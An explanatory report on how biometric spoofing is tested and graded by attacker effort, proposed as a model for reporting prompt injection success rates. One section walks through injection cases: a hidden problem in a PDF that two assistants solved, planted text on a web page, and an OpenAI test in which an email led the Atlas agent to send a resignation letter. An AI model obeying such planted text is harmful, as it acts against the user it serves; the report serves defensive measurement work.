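# Biometric spoofing tests and graded attacker effort as a model for reporting prompt injection rates

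## What are biometric spoofing and prompt injection, and why compare how they are tested?

Biometric verification checks a person's claimed identity against a body feature, most often a face or a fingerprint. People use it to unlock phones and to pass through airport kiosks. Biometric spoofing is the attempt to defeat this check with a fake, such as a printed photograph or a finger cast in gelatin. Prompt injection is an attack on an AI agent, which is software that uses a language model to read material and take actions on a user's behalf. The attacker plants text where the agent will read it, and the agent follows it instead of the user's request.

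Laboratories test biometric products with fakes of graded difficulty, and the share that gets through helps decide whether a product is certified. Developers of AI agents also measure how often prompt injection attacks succeed. Whether these success rates could also be tied to attacker effort and certified depends on how similar the two problems are.

### How a biometric check decides

*A Tale of Two Errors*, an explainer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how a phone checks a fingerprint or face. During enrolment, the owner places a finger on the sensor repeatedly or photographs their face from many angles. The software turns these images into a mathematical description, called a template, and stores it. At each later attempt to unlock the phone, the sensor captures a new sample, and the software makes a second template and compares it with the stored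 one to produce a similarity score. The phone accepts the person if the score is above a set threshold and refuses otherwise.

Each capture of a finger is different, because the skin may be wet or the pressure different, so the owner's scores vary. Strangers' scores also vary, and a few strangers happen to have fingerprints that resemble the owner's. In an invented example with scores from 0 to 100, the owner tries ten times and scores 58, 66, 71, 74, 79, 83, 85, 88, 91 and 94. Ten strangers try once each and score 12, 18, 23, 27, 31, 36, 42, 49, 61 and 68.

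| Threshold | Strangers accepted | Owner refused |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 65 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 75 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The middle column gives the false accept rate (FAR), the share of attempts by the wrong person that the system accepts. The right-hand column gives the false reject rate (FRR), the share of attempts by the right person that it rejects. Because the two sets of scores overlap, no threshold brings both rates to zero. A better algorithm can reduce the overlap, but moving the threshold only lowers one rate by raising the other.

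The right threshold depends on the consequences of each error. NIST suggests that a good balance for a phone might be accepting a stranger once in 10,000 tries and refusing the owner once in 100,000. At the same false accept rate, a busy airport could face many disruptions a day. In a police search of crime-scene fingerprints, a missed match lets a culprit already on file go unnoticed, and a false match points to an innocent person.

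Error rates also depend on what counts as a try. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rulebook of an industry certification programme, counts both errors per transaction, which is a complete try that ends in accept or reject. A transaction may contain several captures, for instance when a wet finger has to be scanned again. A phone may allow five transactions before it falls back on a PIN, so whoever picks it up has more chances to get in than the one measured by a single-transaction rate.

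### Fake faces and fingers

The strangers in the example made no effort to deceive the phone; each just put a finger on it. The FIDO Alliance calls such people zero-effort impostors. The false accept rate covers only them, and according to the Alliance's rulebook, the rate gives no information about a dedicated attack. Mohan (2018), of Google's Android team, made the same criticism in *Better Biometrics in Android P*. He wrote that the two familiar rates came from machine learning, where they measure accuracy on random inputs, and that neither accounts for an active attacker.

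It is hard to set a threshold that stops a good fake but accepts the owner, because the fake carries the owner's features. Suppose a cast of the owner's finger scores 85 in the example above. It passes at every threshold in the table, and a threshold of 86, just high enough to stop it, would refuse the owner seven times in ten. Designers also can't count on fakes being crude. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing defences against fakes, notes that samples from fakes can be of better quality than samples from living people.

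The standard calls spoofing a presentation attack, which it defines as a presentation to the sensor with the goal of interfering with the operation of the system. The object the attacker presents is the attack instrument. All instruments made by the same method form one species, so gelatin fingers made from one recipe are the same species no matter whose prints they copy. Some attackers want to avoid recognition, for example to stay off a watch list, but the attacker who matters for verification wants to be mistaken for someone else.

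Because the threshold cannot separate fakes from real faces and fingers, manufacturers add presentation attack detection (PAD), which tries to do so, often with extra sensors. An impostor with a fake finger then has to pass both PAD, which checks whether the finger is real, and the comparison, which checks whose it is. The spoof acceptance rate is the share of attacks with one species of fake that succeed against the whole system. The standards define it more exactly.

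PAD also makes errors in both directions, letting some fakes through and mistaking some honest users for fakes. Making it stricter will usually annoy more customers.

### How planted text reaches an AI agent

To be useful, an agent must be able to read material from many sources and take actions, and these two abilities together expose it to attack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas views web pages and clicks and types in the user's browser, just as the user would. The agent may encounter emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and forum posts, many of them written by strangers.

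All of this enters the model as text, alongside the user's request. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the weakness to this mixing. A language model does not handle instructions separately from other text. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from everything that came before. In the article's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The line may work because nothing in the model's design marks it as data rather than an instruction.

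Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tried a harmless prompt injection with an algebra quiz. He and his collaborators made two PDF files that looked identical, each with five questions and an optional challenge. A PDF can hold machine-readable text separate from what it displays, and in one file they used this to add a sixth problem, t² − 11t + 24 = 0, which no human reader would see. They then asked two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, for a complete worked answer sheet. Both assistants answered what was on the page when given the clean file, and when given the altered file they also correctly solved the sixth problem, giving 3 and 8.

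Both assistants noticed the oddity. Claude noted on its answer sheet that the item was missing from the printed page, and Codex wrote on its own that it was treating embedded notes as content, not as instructions. The file also contained other hidden requests, including one for the solver's provider and version and one for a cryptographic signature. Neither assistant visibly complied with those.

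Howard ran each assistant once on each file, which he acknowledges is too little to estimate a rate. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of prompt injection attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Howard's quiz shows that an ASR means little unless the reader knows what that goal was. With the same file, an attacker who wanted extra algebra done succeeded with both assistants, while one who wanted to learn which model was at work failed with both.

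Web pages work in much the same way. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, published a fake council page about bin collections containing six planted instructions, most of them invisible to a visitor, and asked his own agents about the bins by three different routes. The software that extracts text from a page dropped two of the instructions and passed on the other four as ordinary text, because it ignores the styling that hides words from visitors. Each time, the agent answered the question, listed the four instructions as untrusted, and did not follow them.

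Saxton was pleased with the result but does not rely on it, because "a refusal the model chooses is a behaviour, not a control". His safeguard is a separate program that cancels any attempt to write, send or run something once the agent has read a web page. The program applies this fixed rule whatever the page contains. This limits the damage an injection can do, but it also blocks some actions the user might want.

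Attacks by email can have worse results. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to look for weaknesses in Atlas, and it produced an email that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. In the demonstration, the user later asks the agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent finds the email while working on the reply and sends the resignation letter. OpenAI used the exploit to make Atlas more secure.

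Criminals have used both routes. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human users. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes websites, found by the security company Zscaler, whose hidden text is meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks people use to deceive other people, rather than simple commands to ignore all previous instructions.

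### Two meanings of "injection"

The word "injection" can confuse people who read about both fields, because biometric data injection has nothing to do with language models. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a specification from the European standards committee, defines it as replacing the sample from the capture device with another one before the system extracts features. For example, the attacker might feed a prepared video into an identity check in place of the camera's picture. The ISO/IEC standard for fakes excludes this because it covers only attacks on the capture device itself. An international standard for data injection was still a working draft in mid-2026, and Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports that it builds on the European text.

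Prompt injection is more like a biometric presentation attack, such as placing a gelatin finger on a fingerprint reader, than like biometric data injection, despite the shared word "injection". In both prompt injection and presentation attacks, the attacker uses a channel that the system has to keep open. A browsing agent, for example, would be of little use if it refused to read web pages. In biometric data injection, the attacker bypasses the sensor.

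### Why the comparison is worth making

PAD is a statistical classifier that sorts what the sensor picks up into real and fake, with some rate of error. Defences against prompt injection vary more. Some are also classifiers, filters that try to spot attacks in incoming text. Others train the model to prioritise the user's instructions, or mark outside material as data. These also work by lowering the probability that an attack succeeds, and an agent that ignores a planted sentence has in effect classified it correctly. Saxton's blocking program does not work this way, and a success rate for the model alone would miss its contribution.

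Attackers in both fields also choose their inputs, and they look for whatever the defence handles badly. Past averages are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker will do. ISO/IEC observe that a tester's experience and knowledge can dramatically change an attack's success rate.

No one can test every attack, either. According to the standard, variations in the mixture, thickness, moisture and age of today's materials already produce tens of thousands of species of fake finger. A proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and its results would not carry over to the next new material. Language allows at least as much variation. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because attacks can be reworded endlessly. He contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers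 can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. He doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a complete fix, and OpenAI also says it is unlikely to be fully "solved".

If some attacks will always get through, it is useful to know how many do and what an attacker needs to carry them out. David C advises organisations that cannot tolerate the remaining security risk to consider not using language models in the system. This is sound advice, but it is hard to follow without an estimate of that risk.

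Biometrics has an agreed way of producing such an estimate. A laboratory fixes the exact product and configuration, attacks it with named species of fake, and reports the share of attacks that succeed for each species and, where needed, a grade for the effort involved. ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, publish the vocabulary and test methods through a joint committee on biometrics. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes login without passwords, sets pass marks and issues certificates, and independent laboratories it has accredited carry out the tests. Google has its own rules for Android phones. Mohan explained that, since 2018, a biometric that fakes defeat too often may still unlock the phone but cannot approve payments.

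The agreement covers how to measure and report. ISO/IEC caution that error rates for presentation attack detection (PAD) are still not necessarily comparable between similar tests, and that a second laboratory may be unable to reproduce the first one's results.

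## Which error rates describe a deliberate attacker?

A laboratory can measure a false accept rate (FAR) without anyone trying to break in. Under the FIDO Alliance's rules, volunteers enrol and then verify as themselves, and the test system stores the samples from these honest transactions. Software later compares each person's stored samples with other people's templates and counts how often it accepts:

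FAR = (zero-effort transactions accepted ÷ zero-effort transactions conducted) × 100%

The Alliance's rulebook repeats a warning from the international vocabulary of biometrics that such comparisons, which testers used to call "impostor trials", do not accurately model how a system behaves when impostors are present.

The rate is still a useful estimate of how often someone who finds a lost phone will unlock it by luck. Experiments show that it can be far from the success rate of fakes.

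*Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022) describes a test with 100 T-shirts, each printed with a computer-generated face. Volunteers wore the shirts in front of a camera, and the researchers passed the printed faces to a commercial face recogniser with no presentation attack detection (PAD). They set the threshold so that the recogniser would match only 0.1% of strangers, counted per comparison rather than per transaction. It matched 99.6% of the shirts when the stored picture was the one on the shirt, and 96.7% when it was a different picture of the same face. A looser threshold that matched 1% of strangers raised these figures to 99.9% and 99.1%. Increasing the error rate for strangers tenfold therefore raised the attacker's success rate by less than three percentage points.

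Other fakes succeed much less often at the same setting. Rathgeb, Drozdowski and Busch (2020), in *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations*, tested a commercial recogniser on pictures of people who had used makeup to look like someone else. With the threshold set to accept 0.1% of strangers, 6.3% of the makeup attacks succeeded. Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, cite an earlier test of custom silicone masks, where at most 28.2% succeeded at the same 0.1% setting. The recognisers differed, so these figures don't fairly rank shirts, masks and makeup. But they show that a buyer who knows only that a system accepts one stranger in a thousand can't tell whether it accepts 6% of fakes or nearly all of them.

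Ibsen and colleagues conclude that systems which recognise real faces better tend to be easier to spoof. In the studies they review of printed photos and replayed videos, more than 90% of attacks usually succeeded, with the notable exception of attacks on an algorithm that also refused many honest users. More accurate systems are plausibly easier to spoof because they have learned to ignore differences in lighting, angle and image quality, and so treat a photograph of the owner as another view of the same face.

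### Android's two attack rates

Google responded to this gap with two new measures. Mohan wrote in June 2018 that Android 8.1 had introduced a spoof acceptance rate (SAR) and an imposter acceptance rate (IAR). SAR covers attacks that use a recording of the owner, such as a photograph of their face or a tape of their voice. IAR covers mimicry, where the attacker tries to sound or look like the owner. Android P, then in development and later released as Android 9, used the two rates to separate strong biometrics from weak ones, with a threshold of 7%. *Measure biometric unlock security*, Android's current guide for manufacturers, instead dates SAR to Android 9.

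The guide gives the formula as

SAR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_E) ÷ (U × E) × 100%

where E is the number of people enrolled, U is the number of unlock attempts with fakes of each person, and Sᵢ is the number that succeed against person i. The guide asks for at least ten people and ten attempts each. If seven of those 100 attempts unlock the phone, the SAR is 7%.

IAR is now used less. It made sense for voice unlocking, where a tester could listen to the owner and copy their tone and accent. Android now considers it unnecessary for fingerprints, and the guide treats the SAR test as sufficient for faces. SAR became the main measure, and it corresponds to a rate in the international standard.

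### Rates for the detector and the whole system

The standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3:2023, separates two questions that SAR combines: whether the detector recognised the fake, and whether the whole system let the attacker in. Its rates for the detector alone are the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER). "Bona fide" here means normal use in good faith. For each species of fake,

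APCER = 1 − (Res₁ + Res₂ + … + Res_N) ÷ N

where N is the number of attack presentations with that species, and Resᵢ is 1 if the detector classes presentation i as an attack and 0 if it classes it as genuine. APCER is thus the share of fakes that the detector takes for real. For the M presentations by honest users,

BPCER = (Res₁ + Res₂ + … + Res_M) ÷ M

which is the share of honest users that the detector takes for fakes.

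For the whole system, the standard uses the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), which this report calls the spoof acceptance rate:

IAPAR = attack presentations accepted ÷ attack presentations made with that species

The relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR), new in the 2023 edition, adds the false reject rate (FRR) at the same threshold:

RIAPAR = IAPAR + FRR

Sometimes a sensor does not react, for instance because a fake finger is too unrealistic to register. The standard counts these cases in a non-response rate, with one figure for each species of fake and one for honest users.

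To see how the error rates differ, suppose a laboratory tests a phone's face unlock with three species of fake, two easy to make and one hard. Each presentation is a complete transaction.

| Presented to the phone | Presentations | No response | Detector: fake | Detector: real | Phone unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo (low effort) | 200 | 20 | 176 | 4 | 3 |
| Video on a tablet (low effort) | 200 | 10 | 174 | 16 | 14 |
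| Silicone mask (high effort) | 200 | 0 | 140 | 60 | 12 |
| Owners' real faces | 1,000 | 5 | 20 | 975 | 965 |

The phone refused owners 35 times: five times the camera did not respond, 20 times the detector flagged a real face, and ten times the comparison failed. The FRR is therefore 3.5%, the BPCER is 2%, and the non-response rate for owners is 0.5%. If the laboratory keeps non-responses in the totals but never counts them as detector errors, the rates for the fakes are:

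| Species | Non-response rate | APCER | IAPAR | RIAPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 10% | 2% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Video on a tablet | 5% | 8% | 7% | 10.5% |
| Silicone mask | 0% | 30% | 6% | 9.5% |

The mask fools the detector most often, but the video unlocks the phone more often because most of the masks that fooled the detector did not look enough like the owner to pass the comparison. A company buying the detector as a component should care about the mask's 30%, because a mask with a better likeness could exploit the same weakness. The phone's owner has more reason to care about the video's 7%.

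Laboratories cannot always separate the two stages. Some products report only that they failed to capture a usable image, so the tester cannot tell whether a spoof check or an ordinary quality check caused the failure. For these products, ISO/IEC provide another rate, the share of attacks from which the system captures a usable sample.

How non-responses are counted can also change a result. The standard leaves the evaluator to define a non-response, for example as no image within five seconds, and to decide when it counts towards the error rates. Android excludes any try in which the phone could not gather enough data to attempt a match. Under that rule, the video in the example succeeded in 14 of 190 attempts, or 7.4%, instead of 14 of 200, or 7%, which would put the same test on the other side of Mohan's 7% line. The FIDO Alliance does not count a failure to capture a fake as an error,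 because some systems may respond to a detected fake this way. ISO/IEC add that a system's designer may prefer no response, since a response could help the attacker learn how the detector works.

### The most successful fake in each tier

Three species produce three spoof acceptance rates, and a real test may cover a dozen or more. The standard allows a laboratory to condense them by attack potential, its measure of what an attacker can bring to bear in knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. The "APCER at the given attack potential" is the APCER of the most successful species at or below that level:

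APCER_AP = the highest APCER among all species with attack potential AP or lower

In the example, the figure is 8% for a low-effort attacker and 30% for a high-effort one. Each level includes everything below it, so the figure cannot fall as the attacker becomes more capable.

IAPAR has a matching version, defined by the most successful species "at the given attack potential". The definition omits "or below", but it makes sense to read it as if those words were there, since someone who can commission a silicone mask can also play a video. The phone's IAPAR is then 7% at both levels, because the video is the most successful fake in each case. Both versions are optional, but the separate rates for each species are mandatory.

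ISO/IEC give two reasons for using the maximum. First, attackers can be expected to choose the most effective fake within their means. Second, they may have fakes the laboratory never tried, and the highest observed rate is a more reliable guide to that danger than a lower one. If attackers know less than the laboratory and choose fakes at random or because they are easy to make, the real rate will be lower than the reported one.

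The maximum tends to overstate the true success rate because of chance variation. Suppose ten species each have a true success rate of 10%, and the laboratory presents each of them 100 times. The highest measured rate will typically be around 15%. Testing more species pushes it up further, so a thorough laboratory can make a product look worse than a careless one would. Readers therefore need the number of species and the number of presentations as well as the rate, and the standard requires laboratories to report both numbers.

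### When the average misleads

ISO/IEC illustrate the choice between average and worst case with two imaginary systems, each tested against the same ten species. System 1 detects every attack with nine of the species and none with the tenth. System 2 detects 85% of attacks with each species.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected on average | 90% | 85% |
| Attacks missed on average | 10% | 15% |
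| Attacks missed with the most successful species | 100% | 15% |

System 1 is better on average, but under the standard it is worse in a security analysis. Once the tenth species becomes known, attackers can use it to get past System 1's detector every time. If something prevents them from using that species, System 1 is better, because any of the ten species can sometimes defeat System 2.

The average forecasts the miss rate for a mix of attacks in which every species is equally common. If a share p of real attacks uses the tenth species, System 1 misses that share and System 2 misses 15%, so System 1 lets in fewer attackers when p is below 15%. That may well be the case in the first weeks after a product's release, when nobody knows its weakness, but it is unlikely once someone posts a video showing how to exploit it.

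Repeated tries shrink System 1's relative advantage even against an attacker who doesn't know about the tenth species. Suppose a phone allows five tries and the attacker brings five different fakes, chosen at random from the ten species. Half of such selections include the tenth, so the attacker gets past System 1's detector half the time. Against System 2, the chance of at least one success in five independent tries is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. System 1 lets in a third fewer of these attackers than System 2 with one try (10% against 15%), but only about a tenth fewer with five. An attacker who knows about the tenth species needs only one try against System 1.

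Preventing attackers from using a particular fake usually requires supervision. A border guard would notice a traveller holding a tablet up to the camera, but could miss one of the T-shirts. Ibsen and colleagues point out that an attacker can wear the shirt under a jacket and open the jacket just before the check, so that the printed face is visible only from the front. In their tests, covering the real face with the hands usually stopped face-detection software from finding it, but the software still found the face on the shirt. Someone covering their face would attract attention at a staffed gate, but might not at an unstaffed one.

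Averages are also easy to improve without improving the product. If the makers of System 1 tested it on ten more species that it already stops, its average detection rate would rise from 90% to 95%, but the original tenth species would still work every time. Separate rates for each species expose this, which is a good reason to require them.

An average can still serve as a second check. For remote identity checks by face, the FIDO Alliance limits both the rate for each species and the rate across all attacks, and Android also sets both kinds of limit. The limit for each species excludes products that are very weak against one species, and the combined limit also excludes those that are mediocre against everything.

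### Why refused users belong in the result

A phone that never unlocks has a spoof acceptance rate of zero. Manufacturers control the threshold, so they can easily lower the rate on a working phone by making it refuse its rightful users more often. In an ISO/IEC example, a system accepts no fakes but refuses its rightful users 65% of the time. At a more sensible threshold, the same kind of system refuses them only 1% of the time but accepts 41% of fakes. A report that gave only the spoof acceptance rate would not show that the first configuration is unusable.

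Rathgeb and colleagues found the same pattern, on a smaller scale, in their makeup test. They attacked one commercial recogniser 428 times and calculated its error rates at four thresholds. The refusal rate here counts only failed comparisons.

| Strangers matched | Owners refused | Makeup attacks accepted | Sum of refusals and accepted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 6.27% | 0% | 6.27% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 2.10% | 2.19% |
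| 0.1% | 0.03% | 6.31% | 6.34% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 17.06% | 17.08% |

The strictest threshold stops every makeup attack but refuses about one owner in 16. Loosening it by one step lets in nine of the 428 attacks and nearly eliminates refusals of owners. RIAPAR, the sum in the last column, is lowest at this second setting.

A detector tested on its own can be made to look good in the same way. *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* also reports results for several detectors that were not trained on shirts. When each was set to miss 5% of the shirts, the best wrongly flagged 18.5% of real faces and the worst flagged 72%. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of them as stopping 95% of T-shirt attacks. A fairer comparison uses what the standard calls BPCER20, the share of honest users flagged when the detector misses one attack in 20.

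A manufacturer could also try to use a strict threshold when the laboratory presents fakes and a lenient one when it tests honest users. The FIDO Alliance rules this out by requiring one fixed threshold for the false accept, false reject and spoof acceptance rates.

RIAPAR makes the trade-off visible in one number. Rathgeb and colleagues credit it to a 2017 paper by Scherhag and others, who wrote it in a longer form that is equivalent to

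RIAPAR = 1 − (share of owners accepted − share of fakes accepted)

A perfect system accepts all owners and no fakes, so its RIAPAR is zero. A phone that unlocks for everyone scores 100%, as does one that never unlocks, because neither distinguishes owners from fakes.

But the sum gives equal weight to an accepted fake and a refused owner, which suits few applications. In the standard's example, the system that accepts 41% of fakes has a RIAPAR of 42%, better than the 65% of the system that accepts none. A bank might reasonably prefer the second system, even if it sends two-thirds of customers to a PIN. RIAPAR can help expose an absurd threshold, but it isn't enough to choose the right one, and it should never be reported without its two components.

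Averaging the detector's error rates, APCER and BPCER, into one score carries the same danger. Researchers have often done this, as in *A database for face presentation attack using wax figure faces* (2019). An average of 5% could describe a detector that misses 10% of fakes and flags no honest users, or one that catches every fake and flags 10% of honest users. ISO/IEC now declare any report of such a combined figure non-conformant. It is a little odd that they also require RIAPAR, which has the same weakness because it adds IAPAR and FRR together. However, a full-system report must also give those two rates separately.

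### A standard without a pass mark

These definitions don't set how low a rate has to be. The ISO/IEC standard covers only methods of testing and reporting, and explicitly excludes any assessment of a system's overall security. The evaluator also decides when a species of fake counts as successful. The standard suggests testing in two phases. The laboratory first looks for species that fool the detector at least once, then tests those extensively and compares their APCER with a threshold it chooses. In the strictest version, the threshold is 0%, and a species counts as successful if it fools the detector once in each phase.

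Conformance therefore describes the evaluation, not the product. A laboratory could test a detector that misses every fake, report an APCER of 100% for each species, and still conform to ISO/IEC 30107-3. If a manufacturer says its product was "tested to" the standard, a buyer still needs the report to find out how well the product detects fakes. The FIDO Alliance and Google, which set the pass marks, also decide which kinds of fake a laboratory must try.

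## How is an attacker's effort graded?

A spoof acceptance rate of 7% is alarming if the fake was a printed photograph, and less so if it was a silicone mask that took a specialist a month to make. Standards bodies and laboratories therefore grade fakes by attack potential, the measure behind the "low effort" and "high effort" labels in the earlier example. The same scale also grades attackers. A product resists an attacker if every attack that works on it requires more time, skill and resources than that attacker has.

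A high detection rate can't replace such a grade, because one fake may still succeed every time, as with System 1 above. Tekampe, Merle and colleagues (2014) call such a fake the "golden fake" in *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks*. Such a system's safety depends on how hard the golden fake is to find and make.

### Points for each kind of difficulty

Tekampe and colleagues wrote for BEAT, a four-year European research project on biometric testing that began in 2012. They built on Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. Evaluators look for possible weaknesses in a product, try to exploit them, and score the effort each successful attack requires. The scheme's general rules don't cover the specifics of faces and fingers. ISO/IEC's *Information security* (2020), the first part of standard 19989,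 adapts them by adding requirements and test procedures for biometric recognition and PAD.

Common Criteria's *Characterizing Attacks to Fingerprint Verification Mechanisms* (2011), a guide for evaluators of fingerprint readers, gives points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4; each extra month adds 3 until the total reaches 13 at four months, then 2, to a maximum of 19 for anything over six months |
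| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product ("window of opportunity") | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

The evaluator adds up the points. The easiest successful attack then determines the product's rating:

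| Points for the easiest successful attack | The product resists attackers up to |
|---|---|
| Under 20 | No rating |
| 20–27 | Basic |
| 28–34 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 35–42 | Moderate |
| Over 42 | High |

Elapsed time includes the work of creating the attack. Knowledge means what the attacker has to find out about the product. The type of sensor is public, for example, because anyone can see it, while details of the spoof detection may be sensitive. Access is harder if the vendor restricts sales, or if a fake works only after many tries. Standard equipment is anything on general sale. An attacker can sometimes order a part from a manufacturer instead of using specialised equipment, which lowers the equipment score from four points to zero.

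The FIDO Alliance takes six factors from BEAT's later work. The sixth is access to the victim's biometric feature, which may be immediate, easy, moderate or difficult. The Common Criteria guide deliberately leaves access out, treating fingerprints as public information and scoring only what the attacker does after obtaining one. ISO/IEC require evaluators to consider access, since people leave fingerprints on surfaces and show their faces in public. Access can make a large difference, because an attacker may find a photograph of the victim on social media in minutes but have great trouble getting the three-dimensional data for a good mask.

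The list of factors may grow, because CEN's *Personal identification* (2024), a working draft of European requirements for biometric products, keeps all six and adds degree of scrutiny and replicability.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

Common Criteria scores every factor twice, once for identification and once for exploitation. Identification means devising an attack and showing that it works against the product, and it may produce a script of the steps. Exploitation means using the attack on another copy of the product, and a different person with only the script may do it. The final score is the sum of the identification and exploitation scores.

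Developing an attack can take far more effort than carrying it out. In one of the guide's examples, an attacker has stolen a fingerprint template and wants to reconstruct the finger from it. Writing software to do this takes an expert more than six months, which scores 19 points for time and 6 for expertise. Once the software exists, a layman can carry out the attack in less than a day, which adds no points. The total is 25, so if this is the easiest attack, the product resists Basic attackers.

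All 25 points describe the first attacker's work. If that attacker publishes the software, the next one can skip that work, and the score could fall from 25 to zero even though the product is the same. Common Criteria warns evaluators that the example ratings assume nobody has published the method, because most of the points are for identification.

### Scoring a moulded finger

The guide also scores a fake finger, cast from a mould of the owner's finger, against three fingerprint readers. The first has no spoof detection, the second has efficient detection, and the third has highly efficient detection.

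| | No detection | Efficient detection | Highly efficient detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identification** | | | |
| Elapsed time | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Access to the product | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Exploitation** | | | |
| Expertise | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Access to the product | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Other factors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1** | **10** | **22** |

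The score for the third reader builds up as follows:

1. Finding a fake that works takes between two weeks and a month, for 4 points.
2. The work needs someone proficient in making fake fingers, for 3 points.
3. The attacker needs inside information about how the reader detects fakes, for 5 points.
4. The vendor sells only to institutions, so it is hard to get a reader to practise on, for 6 points.
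5. The materials are on general sale, for no points. Identification therefore comes to 18.
6. Repeating the attack takes less than a day, but it still needs a proficient person, for 3 points.
7. Even a good fake may need several tries under partial supervision, for 1 point. Exploitation comes to 4, and the total is 22.

Only the third reader earns a rating, and half of its 22 points come from secrecy and restricted sales. If the vendor sold it openly and details of how it detects spoofs became public, its score would fall to 11, far below the 20 needed for a Basic rating. The second reader's score would likewise drop from 10 to 5.

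Another example in the guide confirms this. The attacker starts from a flat image of the fingerprint, which Common Criteria rates as slightly more difficult than starting from a mould. The reader's spoof detection stops more than 80% of fake fingers until the attacker finds the golden fake. But the reader is on open sale and the attack scores only 5, so the product earns no rating despite its detection rate.

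### FIDO's three levels

FIDO certifies biometrics for products such as phones, which anyone can buy and practise on. The FIDO Alliance therefore assume that knowledge of the product is public and access to it is easy, and they drop both factors. They also don't score identification and exploitation separately. The remaining four factors define three levels:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
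| Elapsed time | Up to a day | Up to a week | More than a week |
| Expertise | Layman | Proficient | One or more experts |
| Equipment | Standard | Standard or specialised | Specialised or bespoke |
| Access to the victim's feature | Immediate or easy | Moderate | Difficult |
| Face examples | Printed photo, photo on a phone screen | Video on a screen, paper mask | Silicone mask, 3D-printed face |
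| Fingerprint examples | Printed image of a fingerprint | Gelatin or silicone cast made from a fingerprint image | High-resolution 3D-printed finger, model that imitates sweat or blood flow |

One factor is enough to raise an attack to Level B or C. Playing a video to a face recogniser takes no more skill than showing it a photograph, but FIDO puts the video in Level B because it considers videos harder to obtain. Whether they are harder to obtain is debatable when the target regularly posts videos of themselves.

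This rule can rank attacks differently from Common Criteria, which adds the points together. Suppose a layman needs eight days to make a fake from an easily found photograph, using standard equipment. FIDO's rule puts this attack in Level C because it takes more than a week, but the Common Criteria table gives it only 2 points for identification. An otherwise identical attack that takes a proficient person five days falls in Level B but earns 4 points. Neither method is obviously right. Adding points lets an attacker offset a lack of skill with time, while under FIDO's rule a single serious obstacle is enough to decide the level.

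The rule also affects which attacks a laboratory tries. FIDO's certification tests use only Levels A and B, so they leave out a fake that is difficult in just one respect, even if that difficulty would not deter a patient attacker. The scale also omits some attackers. An identical twin may need no equipment or skill, but FIDO's tests exclude twins. ISO/IEC exclude close relatives from PAD evaluation because it is difficult to collect samples from them.

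Dropping access to the product as a factor makes sense for an attacker who practises on their own phone, but less sense for the attack itself, because the victim's phone allows only a few failed tries. FIDO limits tries through a separate security requirement. In another Common Criteria example, an attacker bypasses a reader's sensor and feeds it stored fingerprint images until one matches. With a FAR of 0.1%, this takes about 1,000 tries on average, or roughly an hour, and the attack scores 24. If the reader locks for an hour after every three tries and the attacker can reach it only a third of the time, the same attack takes about 39 days. Its score rises to 31, which improves the product's rating from Basic to Enhanced-Basic.

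### Attacks move down as tools spread

The levels describe what an attack requires at a particular time. The FIDO Alliance expects ratings to change as information about attacks spreads, and plans to update its rulebook when they do.

They made one such update in August 2023, when they added deepfake videos to the tests at Levels A and B. In these attacks, software animates the victim's face so that it blinks, smiles or speaks, and the attacker plays the result on a screen. The level depends on the tool and on the images it needs:

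- **Level A:** a cheap, readily available tool that needs only one photograph.
- **Level B:** a cheap, readily available tool that needs several images or frames from a video.
- **Level C:** a more sophisticated tool.

The description of Level C still includes video made from a single photograph with sophisticated software. An animated photograph can therefore be in the lowest or the highest level, depending on how easily an attacker can get the software. As sophisticated tools become easier to get, attacks that use them should move to lower levels.

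Price also affects how fingerprint attacks are graded. A mould made on a 3D printer that costs less than $500 can be in Level B, while one made on an expensive high-resolution printer is in Level C. Falling printer prices could therefore move an attack from Level C to Level B without any new discovery.

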